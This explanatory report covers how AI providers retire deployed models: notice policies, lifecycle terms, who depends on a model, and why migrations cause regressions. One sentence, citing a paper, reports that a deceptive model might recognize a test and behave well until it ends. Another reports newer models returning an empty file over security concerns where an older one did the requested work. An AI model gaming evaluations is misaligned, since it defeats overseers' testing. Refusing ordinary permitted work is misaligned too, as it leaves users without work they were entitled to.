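# Retiring deployed AI models that people and businesses depend on

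## What is model retirement, and who depends on a deployed model?

Model retirement is when a company stops offering a particular AI model to its users. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release new models several times a year and switch off older ones on published schedules. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses those schedules to estimate that the median version of a text model stays in service for 16 months. Most retirements are routine, but occasionally a developer has reason to remove a model because it turns out to be faulty. By then, other people's software, procedures and habits may depend on it.

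### Weights, snapshots and aliases

A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Weights do not wear out, and as Zhang and colleagues point out, a system from 2024 answers a question today exactly as it did on its release day. When a model is retired, its provider stops keeping the weights loaded on expensive chips and using them to answer requests. Anyone else who holds the weights can still provide that service, so a developer cannot take back a model whose weights it has published for download (an "open-weights" model).

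A deployed model is one that people outside the developer can use. They reach it through an app such as ChatGPT, a cloud company's platform, or the developer's API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model and receives its answers. Each API request names a model, usually a snapshot, which is a fixed version whose weights do not change. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot that Anthropic dated September 29, 2025. The shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, which Anthropic can point to a newer snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, in 2025 the company typically moved aliases to a new snapshot within a week of its release, and it advised customers to name a specific version in any software already serving real users.

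According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, Claude model names without a date also refer to fixed snapshots, rather than aliases, since the 4.6 generation. A snapshot fixes the model's weights, but Anthropic can still change the software around them, such as the safety filters and the program that routes requests. Those changes occasionally alter the model's observable behavior slightly.

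### The stages of a model's life

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* divides a model's life into four stages. An active model has full support. A legacy model receives no more updates and may later be deprecated. A deprecated model still works, but Anthropic has set a retirement date and recommended a replacement. Requests to a retired model fail. The notice period, which runs from the announcement of deprecation to retirement, is at least 60 days at Anthropic.

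Other companies use the same words differently. OpenAI has three stages and calls the last one "shutdown". Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to many developers' models through a service called Amazon Bedrock. In its *Model lifecycle*, a "legacy" model already has an end date, so Anthropic would call it deprecated. When Microsoft launches a finished model, it sets the end date 18 months ahead, so no separate announcement starts the countdown.

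| Company | Works, no firm end date | Works, end date known | No longer works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Active, Legacy | Deprecated | Retired |
| OpenAI | Active | Deprecated | Shutdown |
| AWS | Active | Legacy | End-of-Life |
| Microsoft, documentation | Preview | Generally Available, Legacy, Deprecated | Retired |
| Microsoft, API status field | Preview | GenerallyAvailable, Deprecating | Deprecated |

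Microsoft uses "Deprecated" in two conflicting ways, as its last two rows show. In its documentation, a "Deprecated" model still works for existing customers but is closed to new ones. In the status field that customers' programs can check, "Deprecated" means the model is gone. An engineer who knows only one of these meanings could misjudge whether a model still works.

Retirement does not always produce an error. Anthropic's API returns a "not found" error when a customer requests a retired model, but Microsoft automatically moves many customers to another model. When two GPT-4o snapshots retired on its platform on March 31, 2026, Microsoft upgraded standard deployments to GPT-5.1. Customers can refuse the upgrade in their settings, but their deployment then stops working on the retirement date. An automatic upgrade keeps the product running on a different model, so the change is easier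 to miss than an error.

### Why developers retire models that still work

Anthropic says in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that it retires old models to make room for new ones, because the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number it serves. It gives no figures, but research on serving systems makes the claim easy to believe. A model can answer promptly only if its weights are already in the memory of GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, so it takes up that memory even when nobody is using it. *C2CServe* (2026) analyzes three weeks of requests to 89 models at Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company. The median active model was idle for 96% of the observed hours but still had to respond whenever a request arrived. Several models can take turns on one chip, but users then have to wait while the system reloads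 an inactive model's weights.

So an old, little-used model costs far more per answer than a popular one. How much more depends partly on engineering. *ModelLess* (2026) describes a replay of traffic to rarely used models in which each service released its GPUs after 60 seconds without a request and got them back when the next request arrived. With a five-second restart and no limit on delays, this freed 47.8% of the GPU time in an ordinary week, but each card had to be woken about 99 times a day. If such methods spread, the cost of running one more old model should fall. Anthropic is exploring whether to keep selected models available after retirement as its costs come down, and meanwhile it preserves the weights.

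Falling demand is the other argument for retiring a model. Zhang and colleagues tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells API access to models from nearly every major developer. Among versions in the top tenth for capability at release, the median one lost half its share of the market's revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period. By the time developers issued their final deprecation notice, a median of 11 months after release, a version had only 2.5% of its peak share left.

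These figures are shares of a market that grew about twelvefold during a typical version's first year, so they make retirement look less painful than it is. Among top versions still on sale after that year, the median one earned only 8% less on OpenRouter than it had just after launch. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, by editing one line of text. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies that have tested a model inside their own systems to switch more slowly, but their data do not cover those companies.

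Developers also retire models for other reasons. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI cited declining use for one batch of removals and a simpler choice of models for another. Amazon wound down several of its Nova models to concentrate on a new flagship effort, according to a Business Insider story relayed in eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026). Developers usually offer a successor, but OpenAI listed no replacement when it scheduled the end of its video model Sora 2 in the API for September 24, 2026.

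### Changing a default, leaving an app, ending API access

When a chatbot starts answering differently, its users cannot easily tell why. The developer may only have changed the default, so that a new model answers unless the user picks the old one from a menu. It may have removed the old model from the app but kept it in the API. Or it may have ended API access, so other companies' products that use the old model also break or switch to another model.

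GPT-4o, the OpenAI model at the center of the best-known dispute over a retirement, shows how far apart these steps can be. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but made no change to the API that day. Developers can still call GPT-4.1 and two snapshots of GPT-4o until January 14, 2027, a shutdown date OpenAI set later, which gives them eleven months more than ChatGPT subscribers had. A headline that a model "has been retired" may therefore apply to only some of its users.

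### Routine retirement and withdrawal for a flaw

Withdrawal, a wider term than retirement, means taking a model out of use for any reason, with or without notice. In a routine retirement, the developer picks a date that suits its computing capacity, recommends a replacement and gives customers time to test it. If the date slips by a month, the main effect is that the developer uses chips to run the old model for another month.

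When a deployed model is flawed, meaning that it behaves in ways its developer did not intend or harms people, a longer notice period prolongs the behavior that prompted the withdrawal. Providers therefore allow for faster retirement in such cases. OpenAI promises minimum notice periods "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", and Microsoft reserves the right to an emergency retirement when a model has security or compliance problems. A replacement is also less likely to be ready, because the developer did not choose the timing, and a closely related model may have the same flaw.

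Full removal is the most extreme option a developer has. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes several responses to a dangerous model already in use. A developer can block particular users, cap how many answers the model gives per hour, filter its outputs or disable features, forbid certain high-stakes uses, or shut the model down. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a company learns that political operatives and industrial spies are exploiting its model, and it brings back an hourly cap for everyone except customers approved in advance, such as emergency services and energy firms. The exemption is sensible but uncomfortable, because the customers who can least tolerate a failure keep the fullest access to a model that the company has judged too dangerous to leave unrestricted.

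### Who depends on a model

A downstream user is anyone whose work or product relies on a model that someone else provides. Their reasons for depending on a particular model vary widely.

Software is the most visible case. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined public code changes in which programmers moved their applications off retired models, and found the model's name written directly into the source code in 94% of them. One application that identified dog breeds hid the error from its missing model and labeled every dog a golden retriever. Changing a name is easy, but replacing a model takes more work if a customer has fine-tuned it by training a copy further on their own examples, because the extra training does not carry over to a new base model. The median migration added 6 lines of code for applications that only send prompts and 693 for fine-tuned ones.

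A model can also be part of an approved process. FedRAMP is the US government's program for authorizing cloud services, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models* lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 separately among the authorized models. An agency limited to the listed models cannot treat the next version as the same product, even if its answers are similar.

Some companies depend on a model because they sell it. Amazon, for example, offers Claude models to its customers through Bedrock. Anthropic notes that platforms run by such partners set their own retirement schedules, so a developer that wants to retire a model everywhere also depends on its resellers to act.

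Other people want one particular model and no other. Attachment is an emotional bond with a model or with the character it presents. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o, adds that people also build working habits and expectations around one model, which may not transfer to another model that can do the same tasks. Usage data loosely fit this idea. On OpenRouter, Zhang and colleagues found that a top version's share of programming use halved in about nine weeks, while its share of role-play use took seven months to halve. Attachment to a character would explain the gap, but so would a simpler reason, that small operators save too little money by switching to bother.

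Researchers, a smaller group, also depend on deployed models. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement cuts them off from models they are still studying or comparing with newer ones, and even a better model can't replace the original for that work.

### Why flaws and dependence collide

People and businesses quickly come to depend on a new model. In the 277 applications Zhang and colleagues had data for, a new top version joined an application's ten most-used models a median of one week after its release, and its share of the application's traffic peaked after about four weeks. Traffic then falls, but dependence keeps growing in other ways as engineers adjust their prompts to the model's quirks, auditors approve the processes that use it, and users accumulate months of conversation with it.

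O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons why testing before release will miss some of a model's flaws. The range of possible uses is too broad to cover, some failures arise only when a model meets other systems or determined attackers, and some harms take time to develop. A deceptive model might also recognize a test and behave well until it is over. A model's abilities can also grow after release, with no change to its weights, when outsiders find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools.

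Who is affected by a model's removal therefore depends on when the flaw is found. In the first two months, the model is near its peak share of use. A year later, the remaining customers may be a small part of the market, but they include those who found it hardest to leave and those who never noticed the deadline. Kim estimates that 82% of migrations came after the old model's shutdown date, even with advance notice, though some of those late changes only cleaned up code that no longer mattered. An urgent withdrawal would give the same customers less warning or none. O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to prepare for one in advance by reserving the right to restrict a model in their contracts and agreeing on fallbacks with customers.

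## How much notice do AI providers give before switching a model off?

Providers decide how much notice to give and publish their rules on documentation pages, which they can change at any time. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models (finished models rather than previews). The minimum is three months for image generators and for specialized variants, such as versions tuned for chat or coding. Previews can be retired with much less notice. OpenAI mentions two weeks, but as an example rather than a guaranteed minimum.

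Anthropic's rule is to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring any publicly released model. Google announces each shutdown individually in the release notes for its Gemini API, where it states no minimum notice period. These practices apply to the developers' own APIs. Cloud companies that resell the same models keep separate schedules.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (release notes) |
|---|---|---|---|
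| Finished models | At least 6 months | At least 60 days | No minimum stated |
| Specialized variants, image models | At least 3 months | At least 60 days | No minimum stated |
| Previews | Much shorter, such as 2 weeks | No separate rule | No minimum stated |
| Earliest retirement date for models still in full service | None stated | Yes, labeled tentative | For some models |
| Exception for safety or compliance | Yes, with no minimum notice | None stated | None stated |

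OpenAI's rule and Anthropic's protect different customers. Anthropic gives each new model an earliest retirement date, normally a year after launch, so a company that adopts a Claude model on its first day can plan for at least twelve months. One that adopts it a year later can count on only 60 days. OpenAI sets no such date at launch, but on any given day its customers should have six months left. That suits slow adopters better, and the organizations with the most testing to do are usually slow adopters.

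OpenAI can retire a model with less notice than usual over safety or compliance concerns, and this exception matters most for a flawed model. In August 2026, OpenAI still promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases. By November it had deleted that promise and kept the exception. Customers lost little, because "reasonably possible" committed OpenAI to almost nothing. In neither version does OpenAI explain what counts as a concern, or whether it will tell customers when it is using the exception. Anthropic's notice policy has no exception. Read literally, it would require Anthropic to keep a dangerous Claude model on sale for two months, which nobody should expect the company to do.

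### How Anthropic's six months became 60 days

Anthropic now promises 60 days' notice before retiring any public Claude model, but it used to promise much more. In the autumn of 2024, it gave each model a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at launch, at least a year ahead, and promised at least six months' notice before retirement. A footnote made an exception for the Claude 1 family, whose customers got 60 days because those models had limited use.

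The dates of Anthropic's notices show roughly when it began giving customers less warning. It gave Claude Opus 3 customers 189 days' notice on June 30, 2025, but gave Claude Sonnet 3.5 customers only 76 days' notice on August 13. The change therefore came within those six weeks, although Anthropic could have changed its rule a little earlier and allowed Opus 3 customers extra time.

Customers who chose a model under the old rule did not keep its protection. Anthropic was already selling Claude Haiku 3 and the first version of Sonnet 3.5 when it promised six months' notice, but customers of those models got 60 and 76 days, respectively. Unless a customer's contract fixes the notice period, the customer can rely only on the rule in force when the notice arrives.

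The one-year commitment has held up better. Every dated Claude snapshot that Anthropic has retired stayed in service for at least twelve months from the date in its name. Anthropic no longer uses the word "guaranteed", and it calls the retirement dates of current models tentative. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, will retire "not sooner than November 9, 2027", a year after its release. But Anthropic retired two snapshots, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, exactly one year after the dates in their names, which suggests that it plans for a year of service even without guaranteeing it.

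### Actual notice and time in service

The companies publish the dates of each notice and each retirement, so the actual notice period is the time between them. Time in service is less exact. The table counts it from the release date for Gemini models and from the snapshot date for Claude and GPT models, which may be a few weeks before release.

| Model | Notice given | Retirement or rerouting | Notice | Time in service |
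|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | Jan 21, 2025 | Jul 21, 2025 | 181 days | 17 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | Jun 30, 2025 | Jan 5, 2026 | 189 days | 22 months |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Oct 28, 2025 | Feb 19, 2026 | 114 days | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | Apr 14, 2026 | Jun 15, 2026 | 62 days | 13 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 30, 2026 | Nov 30, 2026 | 61 days | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 23, 2026 | Jan 22, 2027 | 60 days | 15 months |
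| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Apr 22, 2026 | Oct 23, 2026 | 184 days | 40 months |
| GPT-5 | Jun 11, 2026 | Dec 11, 2026 | 183 days | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | Oct 1, 2026 | Apr 1, 2027 | 182 days | 17 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Oct 14, 2026 | Jan 14, 2027 | 92 days | 29 months |
| GPT-4.1 | Oct 14, 2026 | Jan 14, 2027 | 92 days | 21 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Oct 8, 2026 | Oct 8, 2026 | None listed | 2 months |
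| Gemini 4 Argon | Dec 1, 2026 | Dec 15, 2026 | 14 days | 2 months |

Anthropic now gives less notice than it used to. Every notice since December 2025 has run between 60 and 62 days, so customers should expect to get little more than the minimum notice.

OpenAI's notice periods have been less consistent. According to its list of past retirements, customers of a group of early coding models got three days' notice in March 2023, though one of those models appears again in a later batch with a shutdown date in January 2024. OpenAI later gave customers of one GPT-3.5 Turbo version 312 days, and in June 2024 it gave customers of a long-input version of GPT-4 a full year. Notice for its main models has since settled close to six months, apart from the October 2026 batch. OpenAI still sometimes gives more notice than it has to. Customers of GPT-5.3 Codex got six months, although the minimum for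 that category of model is three.

OpenAI is also retiring models sooner after release. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 lasted 40 months, and the first version of GPT-4o lasted 29. GPT-4.1 will have lasted 21 months when it shuts down, and GPT-5 will have lasted 16. These figures may exaggerate the trend, because a recent model can appear on a list of retirements only if its life was short. As of November 2026, GPT-5.2 had no shutdown date and may yet outlast GPT-5. The bias is smaller for Anthropic, which has retired every model from Claude Opus 4 through Opus 4.5, or scheduled it for retirement, except Haiku 4.5. Those models have service lives of 12 to 15 months, compared with 17 to 25 for the three Claude 3 models. The two most recent models in the newer group have the longest lives in that group, so service lives at Anthropic seem to have stopped falling once they neared a year.

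Google now releases and replaces models much faster. It gave 103 days' notice before it shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on June 1, 2026, and suggested Gemini 3.5 Flash as one of two replacements. A customer who switched to 3.5 Flash on the day of the shutdown could use it for about four months, until Google began sending requests for it to a newer model on October 8. Google did the same that day to Gemini 3.7 Flash, which it had released only 56 days before, with an introductory price that was supposed to last until the end of the year. The release notes contain no earlier warning for either model, although Google may have written to customers directly.

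Google gave only 15 days' notice for three versions of its video model Veo in June 2026, and none of them had "preview" in its name.

Google's reassurances about a model's availability can be short-lived. On September 18, 2026, Google closed the Gemini 2.5 models to new users but described them as "not deprecated" and said service would continue "until further notice". According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash 45 days later, on November 2, and began redirecting their requests on December 1, 29 days after that.

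Google and Anthropic have also deprecated models without setting a retirement date. Anthropic deprecated Claude Mythos Preview on June 9, 2026, and almost six months later its retirement date was still "to be announced". This gives customers more time than usual but no date to plan around.

### The 92-day notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI told API customers using GPT-5.1 that it would shut the model down in six months. Two weeks later, it gave customers using GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" versions of both only three months' notice. It set their shutdown for January 14, 2027, but under its rule for generally available models, the earliest date should have been April 14.

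*The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a post on the web-technology blog Digital Matters, pointed out the mismatch within a week and noted that OpenAI's entry gave no reason. It added that the last weeks of the notice fall over Christmas and New Year, when many small organizations have nobody at work to test a replacement. The date had not changed when the blog checked again on November 26 for *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026).

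None of OpenAI's published categories explains the shorter period. The affected models are not previews or image generators, and they do not resemble OpenAI's examples of specialized variants. OpenAI may be relying on the safety and compliance exception without saying so, or it may have broken its own minimum. If OpenAI invoked the exception openly, customers would know that something about the model had worried its developer and could check their own products for the same problem. Customers who get short notice without an explanation have less time to replace the model and do not know to make that check.

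When OpenAI removed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February, it told API customers that there were "no changes at this time" (OpenAI, 2026). In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, a help page about the removals, the company promised advance notice of future API retirements. One could argue that the removals and GPT-4o's age, more than two years by October, should have prepared customers, but those who took OpenAI at its word had no reason to start moving before October 14.

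A small number of developers complained. On October 30, someone started a thread on the OpenAI Developer Forum about the January shutdown, with "without required notice" in the title. By mid-November it had 200 views and no replies. A plea to keep GPT-4.1 until a replacement behaves the same way drew eight replies. Forum traffic is weak evidence, since large customers take their complaints to an account manager, but these developers seem to mind losing the model more than losing the three months of notice.

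Before the notice, a developer worried in the forum thread *Is GPT 4.1 Mini API getting retired?* that production systems would be "stranded" without a fast model that follows instructions literally and skips reasoning, the intermediate work that newer models do before they answer. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all the retiring models, and according to Digital Matters, it reasons by default. Adapting a system to that takes more of the 92 days than changing the model name would.

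On October 1, OpenAI also announced that it would shut down three text-to-speech models in 97 days. In July and August, it had given six months' notice for other voice and transcription models. OpenAI does not state which notice category its speech models belong to.

### Changing the rule, and changing the date

OpenAI shortened its notice for image models in a more orderly way, by changing its rule first. In June 2026, it gave 182 days' notice to customers of GPT Image 1.5. In August, its three-month minimum still covered only specialized variants. By November, it also covered image generators, and on November 10 OpenAI gave 92 days' notice to customers of GPT Image 2. That model's snapshot dates from April 2026, so the rule changed after its customers had chosen it, much as it did for Anthropic's customers in 2025.

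OpenAI now shuts down fine-tuned copies of a model on the same day as the model itself, but it used to give them longer. When it retired a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in September 2024, it let fine-tuned copies keep running and scheduled their shutdown for October 23, 2026. Existing customers were also told they could start new fine-tuning jobs until January 6, 2027, but Digital Matters reports that OpenAI moved the cutoff to December 15, 2026.

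### Does the warning reach the customer?

A notice helps only if someone reads it and can tell which models it covers. OpenAI and Anthropic email customers who are actively using a model that will be retired. Anthropic sends these emails to customers of its own API and tells customers on cloud platforms to look up the retirement dates that apply to them.

OpenAI's emails have sometimes been wrong. *Deprecation notice*, a forum thread about OpenAI's April 2026 email, begins with a correction that a widely used text-search model on the email's list was not being retired. Other developers found that the list included a model OpenAI had already shut down in March, and an alias without the snapshot behind it. One speech model disappeared from the documentation page and then came back. For the speech models in October, customers received an email about a shutdown that they could not find on the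 page, and the resulting thread drew 16 replies.

Model names can also make a notice unclear. OpenAI's October entry for GPT-4o lists dated snapshots, but most website plugins call a model by its short name, such as "gpt-4o-mini". OpenAI did not say whether the short names would stop working on the same day, so Digital Matters advised readers to assume they would. Developers had asked on the forum for shutdown dates that software could read. OpenAI now includes these dates in the list of models that its API returns, so a customer's own program can warn of a shutdown even if the email notice doesn't arrive.

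### Chat apps carry weaker promises

OpenAI's and Anthropic's minimum notice periods cover their APIs. Anthropic lists four platforms where its retirement dates apply, all of them for developers, and the list does not include its own chat app. Neither company's notice policy includes a comparable promise for subscribers who pick a model from a menu.

Like GPT-4o, other models have left ChatGPT long before the API. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, about four months after its snapshot date, but the API version will run until April 1, 2027, more than a year longer. GPT-5.5 left ChatGPT on October 14, 2026, with no change to its API access.

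Notice in the app has nonetheless improved from very little. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, the programmer Simon Willison wondered in a post whether it would add a deprecation period for consumers. He soon updated the post to report that it had. Most subscribers got 15 days' notice before the model's final removal in February 2026. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until April 3 inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks.

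Providers have some reason to give app subscribers less notice than customers whose software calls a model directly. A subscriber who loses one model can still put questions to another in the app, whereas a program that calls a missing model may stop working. But subscribers can be harmed too, because those who have built a routine around one model get no time to adjust it.

### What happens to a request after the deadline

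OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard APIs reject requests for retired models. Some OpenAI customers can keep an old model running by arranging dedicated capacity, which is computing power reserved for them. Google also used to reject requests for retired models, but since October 2026 it has redirected requests for several of them to newer models.

Like Microsoft's automatic upgrades, redirection keeps most software running, but it can cause problems. Google now sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and charges the newer model's price. According to the notices copied by Releasebot, the newer model no longer accepts some settings the old one did, including those that control how random its answers are, and it won't continue a reply that the customer's software has begun. Software that depends on either feature could still break. Google will send requests for Gemini 4 Argon to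 Gemini 4 Carbon at the same price per token (the unit of text by which providers bill). Carbon may use more tokens on hard tasks, so Google advised customers to check their cap on tokens per answer and how long their software waits for a reply.

Google may feel able to give two weeks' notice or less because a customer who misses the deadline still gets answers from the successor model. Redirecting requests this way would also make a flawed model quicker to remove, provided the successor did not share the flaw. But customers of Gemini 3.7 Flash got no advance notice in October, when another model began answering their requests on the day Google announced the change.

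## Why can software not simply move to the next model?

Developers build software around the way one particular model behaves, including behavior that nobody requested or documented. A programmer can change the model's name in a minute, but finding out what else has changed takes longer. Most applications can eventually move, and some run better afterwards. But someone has to check which answers got worse, and there may not be time to do that if the old model is retired on short notice.

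### How software grows around one model

An application's dependence on a model begins with the prompt, the written instructions sent with each request. Developers test a prompt repeatedly and add instructions to correct the model's mistakes, so the finished prompt leaves out whatever that model did well unasked. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes an example at Tursio, a company whose search software turns plain-English questions into database queries. Tursio built its prompts in 2023 for GPT-4-32k, a version of GPT-4 that accepted long inputs. GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally, and with the same prompts it sometimes failed to sort results by date when a user asked for a trend "over time". GPT-4-32k had sorted them without an explicit instruction in the prompts.

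Ordinary code has to read the model's answers. Verint, which sells software to call centers, requires its question-answering model to reply in XML, a format that labels each part of the answer, and to flag questions it cannot answer. If a label is missing, the code can't find the answer, even though a person could. When Verint had to replace Claude 3 Haiku, it rejected two of OpenAI's open-weight models because they could not produce the XML consistently (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026, *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*).

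Many applications also let the model use tools. A support assistant might look up an order, check the refund policy and then issue a refund, and the code behind those tools expects the calls in that order, with the details in a fixed format. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a system of AI agents for research groups. The system needed no code changes to add a second model from the same family, but it did need changes to add one from another family. The software that ran that model added stray markers to about 3% of the tool names in the prompt, and the model then made calls with malformed details.

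Some applications act on grades that a model assigns. A search engine, for example, might hide every document that scores below 2 out of 3. If the next model grades more harshly, the same cutoff hides more documents. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave unchanged grading prompts to successive versions of four model families and compared the results with human grades from 0 to 3. With the simpler of their two prompts, GPT-4o mini matched the human grade in 56% of cases on one test set and 60% on another. GPT-5 mini matched it in 36% and 39%.

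Finally, people learn a model's refusals and errors and work around them. On Verint's test questions, Claude 3 Haiku answered "I don't know" about 12% of the time, while one candidate replacement did so 1% of the time. A call center that had staffed for the unanswered questions would then have too many people, and perhaps more wrong answers to correct. A replacement can also refuse work that the old model did. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, tested seven Claude models on 25 programming prompts. For one prompt with missing data, Claude Haiku 3.5 produced the requested file, but three newer models returned an empty one because of security concerns.

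The more of these connections an application has, the more code its owner must change. In Kim's study of public code, the median migration added 6 lines to applications that only send prompts, 63 to those that let the model use tools, and 155 to those that look up information in a collection of documents.

### Why a better average does not protect an application

A new model usually scores higher than the old one on average, but the owner of a working application also needs to know whether the cases that worked with the old model still work. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, defined the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of all test cases.

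Suppose a company has 1,000 test cases. The old model gets 900 right and the new one 930.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The average rises from 90% to 93%, but 40 cases that used to work now fail, so the negative flip rate is 4%. From the averages alone, the company can see only the net gain of 30 cases (70 fixed minus 40 broken). The same gain is possible with anywhere from 0 to 70 broken cases. The new model would break none if it fixed only 30 of the old failures, and 70 if it fixed all 100.

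In practice, the fixes do not make up for the 40 new failures. Users had probably worked around the old model's failures or stopped trying those tasks, but they had learned to trust its answers in the cases that now fail.

Some researchers divide instead by the number of cases the old model got right, which would give 40 out of 900, or 4.4%, in this example. The choice of denominator matters more when the old model was often wrong. Yu and colleagues report a 28.0% regression rate for the move from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini and describe it as a share of the older model's correct grades. But accuracy fell by about 21 percentage points, more than losing 28% of those grades could explain. The figure is consistent with that drop if it is a share of all cases, which would mean GPT-5 mini wrongly graded nearly half of the cases that GPT-4o mini had graded correctly.

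Yu and colleagues' other prompt has the model check each document against a list of questions. With that prompt, the same upgrade raised accuracy on both test sets, although 11.5% of cases still went from right to wrong. So whether GPT-5 mini is an improvement depends on how the customer wrote the prompt.

### What happens when only the model changes

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave an early demonstration that a model's output can change between versions. They compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, and the share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, according to Chishti and colleagues.

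In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions 50 times each, changing only the model's name. They counted a question as reliably worse if the chance of a right answer fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was too large to be luck. As a check, they randomly shuffled the answers between the models, and the method then found no reliable changes.

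| Upgrade | Test | Change in average (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
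| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Following instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

After every upgrade, the model did reliably worse on some questions, even when its average score rose. The share of questions affected is probably higher than most businesses would see, because Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests that the models sometimes fail. Easier tests would include more questions that the models always answer correctly, both before and after an upgrade, which would lower that share.

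Much of the decline was in formatting. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 at following instructions when the grading required the exact format, but only 0.04 points lower when it ignored small differences in layout. A program that needs the exact format might reject the new answers, even though a person reading them would hardly notice the change.

Testing each question once, as a hurried company might, is a poor way to find what a new model does worse. Xu and Wu simulated this by drawing one answer per question from each model. Across all nine comparisons, the new model appeared to do worse on 175 questions, but it was reliably worse on only 87 of them. The test also missed 115 of the 202 questions on which the new model was reliably worse.

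Nobody has found a dependable way to predict which cases will break when a model is updated. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in six updates of small open-weight models. In one school-level word problem, a teacher has five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday. The older model found the right total for the week, but the newer model's answer matches a week with only one weekday. The new model's confidence in its answer was the best warning sign on multiple-choice questions, but it worked less well on programming and harder mathematics. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they describe showed a clear net gain. This method also requires keeping the old model running.

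Switching models can also lower the success rate of agents, which work through a task in many steps. *AgentSPEX* (2026) compares coding agents on a set of real software bugs before and after a switch from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. One agent's success rate fell from 78.0% to 71.2%, while another's fell only from 76.8% to 75.6%. The paper attributes the losses to designs that tightly mix prompts and program code, but it also promotes a competing design, so its explanation deserves some caution.

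### Do prompts carry over?

A prompt optimized for one model often works well on another, but it can also reduce accuracy. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports 49 cases in which a prompt optimized for one model was tested on another using chess puzzles. The prompt improved accuracy in 31 cases, reduced it in 16 and made no difference in two. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), however, using a prompt optimized for a different model lowered accuracy on a test of logical inference by 1.4% on average.

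Prompts may transfer well between models on average and still fail completely in particular cases. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers cut the examples in prompts to the minimum each of six models needed. The shortened prompts usually worked on the other models, but in one setting the prompt made for Qwen-2.5-32b worked on none of them.

*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* offers a plausible explanation for the mixed results. In its tests, instructions about what a task means carried over reliably, but rules about output format did not. This fits the experience of both Tursio and Verint.

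Tursio's old prompts passed all of its tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Even a 2% failure rate matters because Tursio makes an average of 33 model calls to answer one question, which gives an answer many chances to go wrong. On GPT-4.5-preview, some answers came back in the wrong format or included remarks that Tursio's code could not interpret. Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview first, but OpenAI then gave three months' notice that it would retire that model, so the company had to move again. After its engineers rewrote the prompts for GPT-4.1 with explicit formatting rules, the software passed every test, according to Tripathi and colleagues.

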